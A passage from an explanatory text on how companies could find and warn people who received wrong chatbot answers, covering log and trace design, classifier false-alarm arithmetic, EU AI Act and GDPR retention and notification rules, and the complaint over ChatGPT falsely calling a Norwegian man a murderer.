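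A recall could start with the model version and the dates. This works well when a fault affects nearly everything a version produced, as with the flattering update. But in the pharmacy case only one conversation in 500 is wrong, so writing to everyone who used that version would mean sending 499 unnecessary letters for every useful one.

Even finding out which version a customer used can be hard. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank that gives its mortgage chatbot to some web and mobile users first and keeps updating it. When the bank investigates an incident, it needs to know which changes were live at the time. In many companies, that information is scattered across experiment records, software logs, configuration files and email threads.

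Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

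That 30% counts people whose messages were misrouted, whether or not they got a bad answer. For another fault, which could put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, Anthropic gave the affected models and dates but not the share of users affected. It also said that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users had not reported as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to find and reproduce the faults.

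Routing records let Anthropic count the people exposed to a fault without reading their chats. The same approach could help warn people if the fault shows up in the records. A wrong sentence about two medicines doesn't show up, because the request goes to the right server and the model answers normally.

Claude Code users had problems again in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that three unrelated changes in March and April had each affected a different group of requests on a different schedule. After fixing the problems, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. A company that gives everyone the same remedy doesn't have to work out who was affected. That makes sense when the remedy is cheap and harmless, but a frightening letter about medicines is neither cheap nor harmless.

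#### Tracing an answer to its source

Many assistants look up documents before they answer. If the log records which documents the assistant used for each answer, staff can list every answer that relied on, say, an out-of-date medicine leaflet.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record of this kind, which they call a governance trace. In their example, an insurance company's assistant wrongly tells a claims officer that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. Ordinary logs might show only that the request took 1.8 seconds. The trace would also show who asked, which passages the assistant retrieved, which versions of the model and its instructions were running, and whether a person reviewed the answer.

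With that information, staff can ask whether the assistant failed to find the relevant passage or found it and contradicted it. In the book, a rule for telling these apart was tested on 600 simulated wrong answers. The rule attributed 306 to the search and 260 to the model's writing, and left 34 undecided. Its result matched the planted cause 91% of the time. In real use, the scores would come from another AI model, which also makes mistakes.

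If the assistant's search missed the right passage, staff running the recall can look for other answers where it missed the same passage. If the assistant found the right leaflet but misread it, a search by leaflet will also return all the customers who got correct answers from it.

The trace's designers acknowledge that it is a large new store of personal data. They suggest shrinking it by replacing most text with a hash, a short code computed from the text. The company would keep the full text only in certain cases, such as when a person had to review the answer or when the answer had become a record, and would delete that text sooner than the rest of the trace.

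The hash chain is designed to reconstruct a single disputed answer, and it works less well for finding many similar ones. Changing one word of an answer changes its hash completely. If a customer has a screenshot, the company can use the chain to check that the assistant wrote the answer, but it can't use the hash to find other customers who got the same advice in different words.

The proposal's rule about which text to keep is also a problem. An answer becomes a record when someone stores it outside the session, sends it to somebody who didn't ask for it, or relies on it. But the chain can't see when a customer at home relies on an answer by taking both tablets. If it keeps no chat history, its software might never mark the most dangerous answers as worth keeping.

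Still, the surviving part of the trace would be useful. The book mentions an Indian rule requiring companies to keep certain logs for 180 days. If the chain kept the trace without the text for that long, it could find on day 120 every customer whose answer had drawn on a bad leaflet. It would not know exactly what each customer had read, so the warning would have to say that the advice *may* have been wrong. The chain would also have six months of entries linking customers to medicines, which are sensitive even without the conversations. An index record designed only for warnings could hold less of this information.

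Answers do come in batches in one case. To save money, some companies store an answer and reuse it when another person asks nearly the same question. Everyone who gets the stored answer reads identical words, so its hash works much like a batch number. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend clearing stored answers after seven days, but the trace could keep the hashes for longer.

#### Searching the text

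If the conversations still exist, staff can search them for the names of the two medicines. This is quick, and it is easy to explain to a regulator, but it misses customers who misspelled a name, used a brand name, or wrote "my heart pill". It also returns conversations in which the assistant gave the right advice.

The chain could instead use a classifier, a program that flags conversations that seem to contain the wrong advice. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, and the chain runs it on the 333,333 conversations still on record, of which 667 contain the wrong answer.

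The classifier flags 633 of the 667 dangerous conversations. It also flags 1% of the 332,666 harmless ones, or about 3,327, so only about 16% of its roughly 3,960 flags are correct. Harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by about 500 to one, so even a 1% error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

If the error were rarer, appearing in one conversation in 100,000, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. An error like this could easily be that rare in a big consumer chatbot, because its users ask about everything and very few ask about any given pair of medicines. The company may still have the conversations, but finding the ones with the wrong advice is harder for it than for a pharmacy.

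Searching for the medicines by name first helps. Suppose 5,000 of the stored conversations mention both medicines and all 667 wrong answers are among them. At the same error rates, the classifier would flag about 676 conversations, 94% of them correctly. But these conversations resemble each other, so the classifier would confuse them more often. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would flag about 1,066, 59% of them correctly. That is still far better than the 16% without the name search, but it would miss anyone whose conversation doesn't use one of the names searched for.

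The chain could also skip the checking and write to everyone the classifier flagged in the full search. It would send about six letters for each customer who had received the wrong answer. The ratio for the breast-screening letters was much higher, at about 39 to one, but the chain would still worry more than 3,000 people unnecessarily.

Alternatively, a pharmacist could read the flagged conversations. At two minutes each, 3,960 conversations would take one person 132 hours, or about three and a half weeks. If automatic deletion kept running, fewer than 150 of the 667 wrong answers would remain on record by the end. The chain would therefore need to save the flagged conversations and their account details before the review began.

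## How long must AI records be kept in the EU, and how long may they be?

No general EU rule currently requires a pharmacy chain to keep its chatbot's conversations. From the end of 2027, the AI Act will require logs from "high-risk" systems to be kept for at least six months, but most advice chatbots fall outside that category. The GDPR sets no fixed maximum, but a company may keep data that identifies people only while it can explain why it still needs the data. Based on court rulings and guidance so far, the chain could probably keep a short record for several months to warn people, but it would struggle to justify keeping every conversation about customers' health for that long.

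### The six-month minimum

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically for as long as they are in use. The records must help the provider and deployer notice when the system becomes dangerous and check how it performs after release. The Act specifies what to log only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Providers of other systems choose which events to log. A log of times, model versions and error codes might therefore satisfy Article 12 but be useless for recalling advice, because it contains neither the answer nor a way to reach the customer.

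The provider must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. Each firm must keep only the logs under its own control. In the pharmacy example, the software company would keep the conversations. It is less clear whether the chain's table matching session codes to customer accounts is a log that the AI system "automatically generated". If it isn't, both firms could comply with the Act and still be unable to find the affected customers.

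The AI Act's six-month requirement applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Other laws can require longer retention. For example, EU financial rules make investment firms keep phone calls and electronic messages about client orders for five years, so a chatbot's messages about such orders would have to be kept that long too.

None of the AI Act's logging duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are, or are built into, regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act,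 lists 11 changes the regulation made, none of them to the logging articles. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

### Which chatbots are high-risk?

The Act's list covers eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Within those areas, it mostly includes systems that help make decisions about people, so a chatbot that explains the rules to them usually isn't included.

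| System | High-risk? | Logging duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| City chatbot that explains how to apply for a benefit | Usually not | None |
| City system that assesses who qualifies for a benefit | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Bank chatbot that explains mortgage fees | Usually not | None |
| Bank system that scores a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Pharmacy chatbot that repeats what medicine leaflets say | Probably not | None |
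| Software that checks a patient's own medicines for dangerous combinations | Probably, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The pharmacy assistant could fall into either of the last two rows. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case about prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect dangerous drug combinations. Most software that informs treatment decisions needs approval from an outside assessor, and a medical device that relies on AI and needs such approval is high-risk under the Act.

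Much depends on what the supplier says the assistant is for. If it sells the assistant as a source of general information, it can argue that the device rules don't apply, but that argument is weaker if the advertising invites customers to type in everything they take. A chain that offers a general-purpose chatbot as a personal interaction checker could become the provider under the Act and take on the provider's duties.

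Regulation 2026/1744 narrowed one of the ways an AI system can count as high-risk. An AI feature inside a regulated product is no longer a safety component if its only job is something like helping the user. A help chatbot on the screen of a hospital scanner would probably not count as one, unless its failure could endanger someone. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product laws already give equivalent protection, so the logging duty for medical software could be reduced before it takes effect.

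Asking ChatGPT and similar assistants about medicines doesn't make them high-risk, because their makers don't offer them for that purpose. The answers most likely to need recalling therefore come largely from systems with no minimum retention period.

### How the GDPR limits storage

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, the chain must specify its purposes when it collects data, and may later use the data only for those purposes or compatible ones. Those purposes also determine how much data it may hold, under the data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c), and how long it may keep the data, under the storage limitation rule in Article 5(1)(e). Article 25 requires the chain to build these limits into its systems and, by default, to store data only as long as necessary for each purpose. The chain may therefore break the rule if a programmer accepts a setting that stores conversations forever,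 even if nobody made a decision about privacy.

The chain also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. These include the customer's consent, a contract with her, a legal obligation and a legitimate interest that her rights don't override. Health data needs a second ground under Article 9.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company doesn't have to keep identifying information just to comply with the regulation. If the chain has deleted its table of session codes, a customer who wants a copy of her data can't make the chain rebuild the table, though she can supply details that help it find her conversation. The article doesn't stop the chain from keeping the table for another lawful reason, such as sending warnings.

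The Court of Justice applied the storage rules strictly in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. Two people had been discharged from their remaining debts after insolvency. Germany publishes such discharges in an online register for six months. SCHUFA copied them and kept them for three years, as its industry's code of conduct allowed. The Court ruled that a private agency may not keep this information for longer than the public register does. Under German law, a person's interest in a fresh start outweighs the public's interest in knowing after six months, and an industry code couldn't change that. If SCHUFA held the data unlawfully, it had to delete it.

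A less famous ruling from October 2022 is closer to the pharmacy case. After a server failure, the Hungarian telecoms company Digi copied customer data into a test database to run tests and fix errors. It forgot to delete the copy, and about a year and a half later an ethical hacker accessed data on some 322,000 people. The Court accepted that fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose of serving those customers, but ruled that Digi could not keep the database longer than the tests and repairs required.

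### The argument for keeping records to warn people

Anyone who wants to defend a warning record under the GDPR could argue as follows:

1. The GDPR measures storage against a purpose, so a company may keep identifying data while a legitimate purpose needs it.
2. Warning people about dangerous answers is a legitimate purpose, and a company can state it in advance.
3. The GDPR provides a legal ground for storing data for that purpose.
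4. The company could not warn people as effectively with less data or a shorter period.

It would follow that the company may keep what it needs for a warning until a warning would no longer be useful.

How long a company may keep data depends on why it keeps it. In *Digi*, the limit depended on how long it took to correct the errors, and in *SCHUFA* the Court also started from the data's purpose. SCHUFA lost because lawmakers had already decided how long that information should matter. No law sets a comparable maximum for chatbot answers, so a company has to set its own period and justify it.

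#### Is a possible error a purpose?

The reason "in case it is needed" would justify keeping any data forever. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, which became final on 10 November, require an interest to be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". On the day a customer chats with the assistant, nobody knows whether its answer was wrong, and in the pharmacy example 499 out of 500 conversations contain no such error.

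The Court has also objected to storing everyone's records for the sake of a few. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep data on everyone's calls and internet use for six months to two years, partly because the law covered people with no connection, however remote, to serious crime. Similarly, almost all of the chain's customers have no connection to any wrong answer.

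But an interest can be present before anyone has been hurt. In 2019 the Court considered security cameras in a Romanian apartment building that had already had thefts and vandalism. It said the owners' interest must not be hypothetical, but it didn't require proof that someone had already threatened their safety. A pharmacy assistant that sometimes gives dangerous answers poses a present risk, which the chain can document with its test results and the errors it has already fixed. Another difference is that the police could use the telecoms records against the people they described, while the chain wants to contact customers for their own good.

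The chain would still need to describe its purpose narrowly. "Safety" would be too vague, but "telling customers that an answer about combining medicines was wrong" makes clear who benefits and which records matter, and it excludes answers about opening hours.

It also gives the chain a way to choose how long to keep records. If its past errors all came to light within 120 days of the first wrong answer, 120 days of records would have covered every recipient, and the chain would need another reason to keep them longer. The chain only has to note when each error began and when someone found it, which requires no customer data. A company with no such history would have to guess, but it could start with a cautious period and review it after a year.

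The objection is much weaker once someone finds an error. The chain then has a particular group of people to warn, and it can fairly pause deletion of conversations that mention the two medicines. Pausing deletion of all remaining conversations might be fair for the few days the search takes. If nobody remembered to end the pause, the chain would be in Digi's position.

#### Health questions need a second ground

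If a law requires the chain to keep logs, that obligation gives it a ground under Article 6 for doing so. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) take this approach to the Digital Services Act, a safety law for online platforms. They allow the Act's duty to protect children to justify using personal data if the platform shows that this is necessary and proportionate, but they advise against permanently storing a user's age on the basis of that duty alone. By the same reasoning, a logging duty would justify keeping the required logs for the required time, but not a permanent archive.

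Without such a duty, the chain would probably rely on its legitimate interest in warning customers. It would have to weigh that interest against the customers' interests before it starts, and tell them about it. The EDPB's chapter on particular uses covers fraud prevention, marketing and network security, among others, but has no heading for safety warnings, so the chain would have no model for this weighing.

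A pharmacy can't rely on a legitimate interest alone, because Article 9 doesn't list it among the grounds for using health data. In October 2024 the Court ruled that what customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online is health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. A conversation about whether two medicines are safe together must be at least as revealing.

The chain could ask for explicit consent, for example with an unticked box offering to contact the customer if the answer she received turns out to be wrong. This is the cleanest option, but it leaves out everyone who ignores the box, and the customer can withdraw her consent later. Article 9 also allows the use of health data for care or treatment under a professional duty of secrecy. This seems to cover a pharmacist who checks old answers and phones patients. It fits a software supplier searching the same answers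 less well, unless the supplier works under the pharmacist's responsibility. A third ground covers public health, including the safety of medicines, but a company can use it only if EU or national law provides a basis.

Under Article 9, protecting someone's life is a ground for processing health data only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. A customer reading her email at home can be asked for consent, so this ground does not cover her data.

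A bank or city office has a similar problem, because people tell chatbots things they weren't asked about. Someone asking to postpone a mortgage payment may mention her chemotherapy. In a 2023 case against Meta, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under Article 9. An operator that stores complete conversations therefore has to assume that some of them are health data. Recording only the date and the topic "mortgage fees" largely avoids this.

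#### Could the chain warn people with less?

The fourth step is the weakest. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company can't rely on a legitimate interest if it could reasonably achieve the same aim just as effectively in a less intrusive way. A notice on the pharmacy's website needs no stored data, but it probably won't reach a customer who asked one question two months ago. The chain can reasonably say that a notice to everyone is less effective, at least for a danger that only a few people face.

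A company has a harder time justifying why it keeps the text of every conversation along with the customer's name. To write to a customer, it needs her contact details and some reason to think she got the wrong answer. For many errors, the date and subject of the conversation could be reason enough, though without the text the company would send some unnecessary letters. The design of such an index record, discussed later, matters legally as well as technically, because a larger record becomes hard to defend if a smaller one works nearly as well.

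A large archive can harm the people whose records it holds. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen notes from the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo tried to blackmail its patients. Courts can also order companies to preserve and produce conversations, as happened to OpenAI in its dispute with the New York Times. Since August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let authorities in one member state order certain online services in another to hand over stored data within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency. Good intentions wouldn't entitle the chain to refuse a lawful order.

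In the pharmacy example, keeping conversations for 90 days instead of 30 would let the chain reach 1,026 recipients on day 90, up from 342. The chain would also hold about 667,000 more conversations, or roughly 975 for each extra person warned. A dangerous drug combination might justify that, since one warning could prevent a death, but a mistake about loyalty points would not. The comparison assumes that the chain keeps whole conversations. A leak or a court order would do much less damage if the chain kept only short entries.

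A company may fear that customers will use the records to sue it, but that fear should carry little weight against keeping them. The GDPR's test weighs the company's interest against the customers' interests, which include being able to prove that they got bad advice. A stronger objection to keeping the records is that strangers' lawyers might read customers' conversations in an unrelated dispute.

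Customers' reasonable expectations count too. Someone who was told that the chain deletes chats after 30 days doesn't expect it to keep them for six months, so the chain would have to tell customers before extending the period for old conversations. A customer can also object under Article 21 to processing based on a legitimate interest. The chain would then need compelling grounds to continue. The warning is for her benefit, so the chain's belief that it knows better than she does would be a weak ground.

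The argument holds for a limited record that contains little or no text, has a stated purpose, and is kept for a period based on how long errors take to surface. For health advice, it also needs consent or a pharmacist's involvement. It does not hold for a general archive of conversations, which most people probably have in mind when they say that privacy law prevents recalls.

### Does splitting the records change the limit?

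Under the EDPB's pseudonymisation guidelines, replacing names with codes can make it easier for the chain to rely on a legitimate interest or to show that a new use of the data is compatible with the old one. The chain's obligations continue, because it holds the key that links the codes to the names.

The supplier's position has been less certain since the Court's ruling of September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank whose sale it arranged in 2017. It sent the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and its privacy statement didn't mention Deloitte. The Court held that such data might not be personal for a firm that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, as PPC Land's *EDPB replaces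 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* reports. But the SRB's duty to tell people where their data would go depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, and it could.

A pharmacy chain would be in the SRB's position. It must tell customers about its software supplier, and the GDPR's storage limits apply to its own records even if the supplier sees only codes. A supplier that handles the conversations only on the chain's behalf must follow the chain's deletion instructions anyway.

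The EDPB drafted its pseudonymisation guidelines before this ruling and was still working on them in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. Its guidance on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together was also unfinished when the EDPB (2026) reviewed its 2025 work that spring. Fazlioglu (2026) writes in *EU AI Act*, an overview for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the two laws overlap and are in some cases in tension and inconsistent.

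The separate proposal to amend the GDPR, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, had not become law by early December 2026. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that. Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy to consider, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the privacy campaign group noyb.

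None of the reported changes would set a retention period for chatbot records. A compromise draft from September, seen by the regulatory news service MLex, would have treated pseudonymised (coded) data as not personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual. The October position adds wording on when someone counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). If something like this passes, some suppliers could keep coded conversations for years. That wouldn't extend the period in which a recall is possible unless the chain also kept its table of codes, which would still be personal data.

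### When the user has already asked for deletion

Suppose a customer asks about the two medicines on day 10, and on day 15 asks the chain to delete everything it has on her. On day 90 the chain discovers that the answer it gave her was wrong.

Article 17 gives her a right to erasure in several situations, for example if the chain no longer needs the data or she withdraws the consent it relied on. The chain must act without undue delay and normally has to tell her within a month what it has done. By day 90 it should have no record connecting her to the answer, so only a broadcast notice could reach her. Losing the ability to warn her doesn't breach the GDPR, though another law might require more of the chain.

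The chain might have been able to refuse part of her request. The right to erasure doesn't apply where a company needs the data to meet a legal obligation, to protect public health on certain grounds, or to bring or defend legal claims. The last exception would let the chain keep the conversation of a customer who has already complained of an injury. It can't sensibly cover everybody's conversations just because anyone might sue.

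It is unclear whether the customer can have her data deleted from the six months of logs that a high-risk system has to keep. Article 17 makes an exception for data that the law requires a company to keep, but the AI Act requires the logs to be kept unless data protection law provides otherwise, so each law seems to defer to the other. The most sensible reading is probably that the customer can't force the chain to delete a log that the Act specifically requires, but that the chain must remove anything the Act doesn't require. For a log of dates and model versions, that could mean removing her name, which the chain would need for a recall. Until the EDPB or a court settles the point, two careful companies could reach opposite answers.

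If the customer asks for deletion after the chain has found the error, the chain should tell her about the wrong answer before it deletes the record. It still has her contact details, she has just written to it, and a warning takes no longer than the confirmation it has to send anyway.

Many services also take time to erase a chat after a user deletes it, up to 30 days at OpenAI and Anthropic. If an error comes to light during that time, the company still has the conversation, but the user has asked for it to be deleted. The GDPR has no specific rule for this, and a company that searched deleted chats would be in a weak legal position if they included health data. It could avoid the problem by asking users on the deletion page whether they still want to be told about dangerous errors until the chat is erased.

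## Does the law require telling people who received a wrong answer?

Companies usually have no legal duty to tell people that their chatbot gave them a wrong answer, and neither EU nor US law has a general rule requiring it. The AI Act requires companies to inform each other and the authorities, and the GDPR requires them to tell people about leaked data but not about bad advice. Medical device law comes closest to requiring companies to recall wrong advice, but it covers only some health assistants. Regulators can order warnings, and courts can make a company pay for staying silent. However, several of these rules excuse a company that can no longer identify the people concerned.

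### What the AI Act requires

The Act's definition of a recall stops at the deployer, so it doesn't cover a customer asking a question at home. Other articles make companies report problems:

| Article | Who must act | When | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20(1) | Provider | The system breaks the Act's rules | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and the provider's EU representative |
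| 20(2) | Provider | The system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | The authorities, and any outside body that certified the system |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Normal use may create such a danger | The provider or distributor, and the authorities |
| 26(5) | Deployer | A serious incident | The provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
| 26(11) | Deployer | A system on the Act's list of sensitive uses helps make decisions about people | Those people, but only that the deployer is using such a system |
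| 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| 73 | Provider | A serious incident | The authorities |

Only Article 26(11) requires notifying the people the system affects. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a bank that uses AI to score credit must tell applicants that it does. It doesn't have to contact them again if a score turns out to be wrong. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision, but someone who doesn't know that anything went wrong has little reason to ask.

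If the pharmacy assistant counted as high-risk, the software company would have to tell the pharmacy chain about the fault. The European Commission's *Article 20*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, doesn't oblige either firm to tell customers. Articles 20 and 26 start to apply on the same dates as the logging rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 20*. Everything in the table except Article 55 covers only high-risk systems, so those rules will never apply to most advice chatbots.

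An incident is "serious" only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an illness that puts someone in hospital as serious harm to health. The provider has 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died. A deployer has 24 hours to tell the provider. The draft covers reports, investigations and cooperation with the authorities, but has no step for telling other people who got the same output. If the chain discovered the error before anyone fell ill, it wouldn't have a serious incident to report.

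The draft could indirectly help a provider recall wrong advice. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The European Commission suggests considering whether a change makes events harder to reconstruct, and gives changes to log files as an example. Letting automatic deletion continue after an incident might count as such a change. A provider that paused deletion for the investigators would also keep the records it needs to warn people.

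The Commission's draft also gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. But under Article 73(10), providers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because device law already covers injuries. Software that reads scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, so Article 73 would mostly not cover this example.

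### When a regulator can order a warning

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation lists measures the authority can require, including alerting the public to the risk and alerting "end users at risk". The AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems.

This route became more important in July 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the AI Office the same powers over most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If ChatGPT gave dangerous advice about two medicines, the AI Office could probably order OpenAI to show a warning to the people who had asked. If OpenAI no longer knew who they were, the AI Office could order it to warn all users.

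The 2019 regulation defines an end user as a consumer or professional to whom someone has made the product available. Someone using ChatGPT at home easily fits this definition. The pharmacy chain's software supplier might argue that the chain is the only end user, because the supplier made the assistant available to the chain. A customer could reply that the chain made it available to her. No court appears to have decided the point.

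An authority can use this power only after it learns of the problem and finds that the system endangers people or breaks the rules. Complaints and incident reports matter because they could lead to the only warning that AI law can guarantee.

### When the assistant is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer that takes action to reduce the risk of a serious incident must promptly tell the device's users through a "field safety notice". Hospitals receive these notices about faulty pumps and scanners, but the regulation defines a user as any health professional or lay person who uses the device. If the pharmacy assistant is a medical device, the duty therefore covers a customer who typed in her two medicines. It applies even if nobody was hurt, because a serious incident includes a malfunction that might have led to death or serious harm.

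A manufacturer could still try to satisfy the rule with a notice saying only that it has updated its interaction checker. That would be useless to a customer who asked on day 10 and is still taking both medicines on day 90. Because the notice is meant to prevent harm and she is still in danger, the better reading of the rule is that the notice must say earlier answers may have been wrong.

The regulation's tracing rules also don't ensure that past recipients who must be warned can be found. For at least 10 years, companies must be able to name the businesses, hospitals and health professionals they directly supplied with a device, but they have no such duty for lay users. The software company must therefore know that it supplied the pharmacy chain, but neither firm has to know which customers used the assistant.

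### Is a chatbot a product?

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires companies to warn consumers about dangerous products and to directly contact those they can identify. It would create a duty to recall wrong advice if a stand-alone chatbot were a product.

The regulation defines a product as an "item" that consumers are likely to use, including one supplied free or as part of a service, but doesn't mention stand-alone software. The argument for including chatbots is that companies must consider a product's learning and predictive functions when they judge its safety under the regulation. The AI Act's preamble also describes the regulation as a safety net for AI systems that aren't high-risk, and the Act leaves product safety law unaffected, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

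The argument against covering chatbots is that the word "item" suggests a physical object, while a chatbot in a web browser looks more like a service, which the regulation doesn't cover. The safety-net passage also refers to AI systems "related to products", which may mean only AI inside a toy or a speaker. EU lawmakers named software explicitly when they rewrote the product liability rules a year later, so they could have named it here too. The regulation clearly covers a talking toy that gives children dangerous advice, but probably not a website assistant. It wouldn't cover a bank's wrong answer about mortgage fees in any case, because it protects health and safety.

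### A man ChatGPT called a murderer

Article 34 of the GDPR requires a company to tell people about a security breach that is likely to put them at high risk, or to make a public announcement if contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort. The pharmacy chain would therefore have to tell its customers if a hacker copied their conversations. Article 34 would not require it to tell them that the conversations contained a potentially fatal error, because a wrong answer isn't a breach of security.

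Article 19 of the GDPR is a better candidate for such a requirement. When a company corrects, erases or restricts the use of a person's data under their GDPR rights, it must tell "each recipient" to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The article protects the person the data describes, so it fits a false story about someone better than it fits bad advice.

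Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, though the answer got his home town and his number of sons right. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy rule (*Complaint*, 2025).

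In one heading of the complaint, noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI restrict its use of Holmen's data and notify "all the recipients of the output". In the paragraph underneath, it asks only for a temporary limit on processing during the investigation. It relies there on the authority's general power to limit processing rather than the specific power in Article 58(2)(g) to order that recipients be told. The Irish regulator had taken the lead by June 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026, according to noyb. A decision could easily leave open whether recipients must be told.

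#### Are the readers "recipients"?

Under the GDPR's wording, a user who read the story about Holmen is a recipient. The definition includes any natural person to whom a company discloses personal data, whether or not they wanted or kept it. The story is personal data even though it's false, since otherwise the accuracy rule would have nothing to correct.

OpenAI could object that lawmakers were thinking of a different situation, such as a credit agency that sends a wrong entry to several banks. A chatbot writes each answer anew, so there may be no stored entry about Holmen to correct. *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) describes a similar view from Hamburg's data protection authority. The authority holds that a language model contains no personal data, so people can't demand that a company correct the model, but they can demand correction or erasure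 of the system's inputs and outputs.

Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, reject the claim about models. They cite research that locates individual facts in particular parts of a GPT model, and note that encrypted text is still personal data even though it is unreadable. This dispute matters less for Article 19, because on either view the answer is personal data and OpenAI showed it to a particular user. Hamburg's focus on outputs arguably helps Holmen, because the text to erase is the same text that the reader received.

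A company might also say that Article 19 never applied because it corrected nothing and only added a filter, which is the usual remedy. When the privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff complained that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, OpenAI put what he described as a filter on his name. In an earlier case, brought by noyb in April 2024 over a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could only block all information about him. Writing for the IAPP, Christakis describes systems that check for an approved removal request before they produce anything about a person.

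All of this changes only future answers. But if a company relies on a filter, and the filter counts as correcting or erasing the data, Article 19 requires the company to tell the people who already read the false version. If the filter doesn't count, the company hasn't done what the person asked.

#### Finding and telling the readers

OpenAI could find the readers fairly easily in Holmen's case if it still had the chats. Few people ask about a private citizen, and his full name is a much better search term than two common medicines. A search for a common name would also bring up chats about many other people. Either way, OpenAI would have to search strangers' conversations for the name of someone they had looked up, which is intrusive even if Article 19 gives it a legal reason to do so. Holmen is the only reader identified in the complaint.

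noyb also wants OpenAI to delete the false output. OpenAI would have to notify the people who read the story before deleting anything. If it deleted every copy first, it would lose its record of who they were and could then say that telling them was impossible.

Article 19 also lets the person ask who the recipients were. In January 2023, in a case against Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that people are generally entitled to the names of recipients, not just categories. If that applied to a chatbot, Holmen could find out which neighbour or employer had looked him up. But those users have privacy rights too, and the Court said that the right to data protection is not absolute. A regulator would probably let OpenAI warn the users and tell Holmen only how many there were.

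#### Does wrong advice count as data about the customer?

A pharmacy customer might try to use the accuracy rule herself by arguing that "you can safely take both" is false information about her. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. But in a 2014 case about Dutch immigration files, it ruled that an official's legal analysis was not itself personal data, even though it concerned the applicant, and that the applicant couldn't use privacy law to have it corrected. A general statement about two medicines is less about the customer than an examiner's comments or a legal analysis. Even if she won, she would only get a corrected record, and she would have to know about the error before she could ask for the correction.

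#### Libel

Holmen could also sue for libel. Binns and Edwards think this remedy is possible but not ideal, because the rules differ widely between countries and focus on damages, whereas victims mostly want the statement to stop appearing. English courts can order a losing defendant to publish a summary of the judgment, and can decide where and how if the two sides can't agree. In theory, a judge could have the summary shown to the users who saw the false statement.

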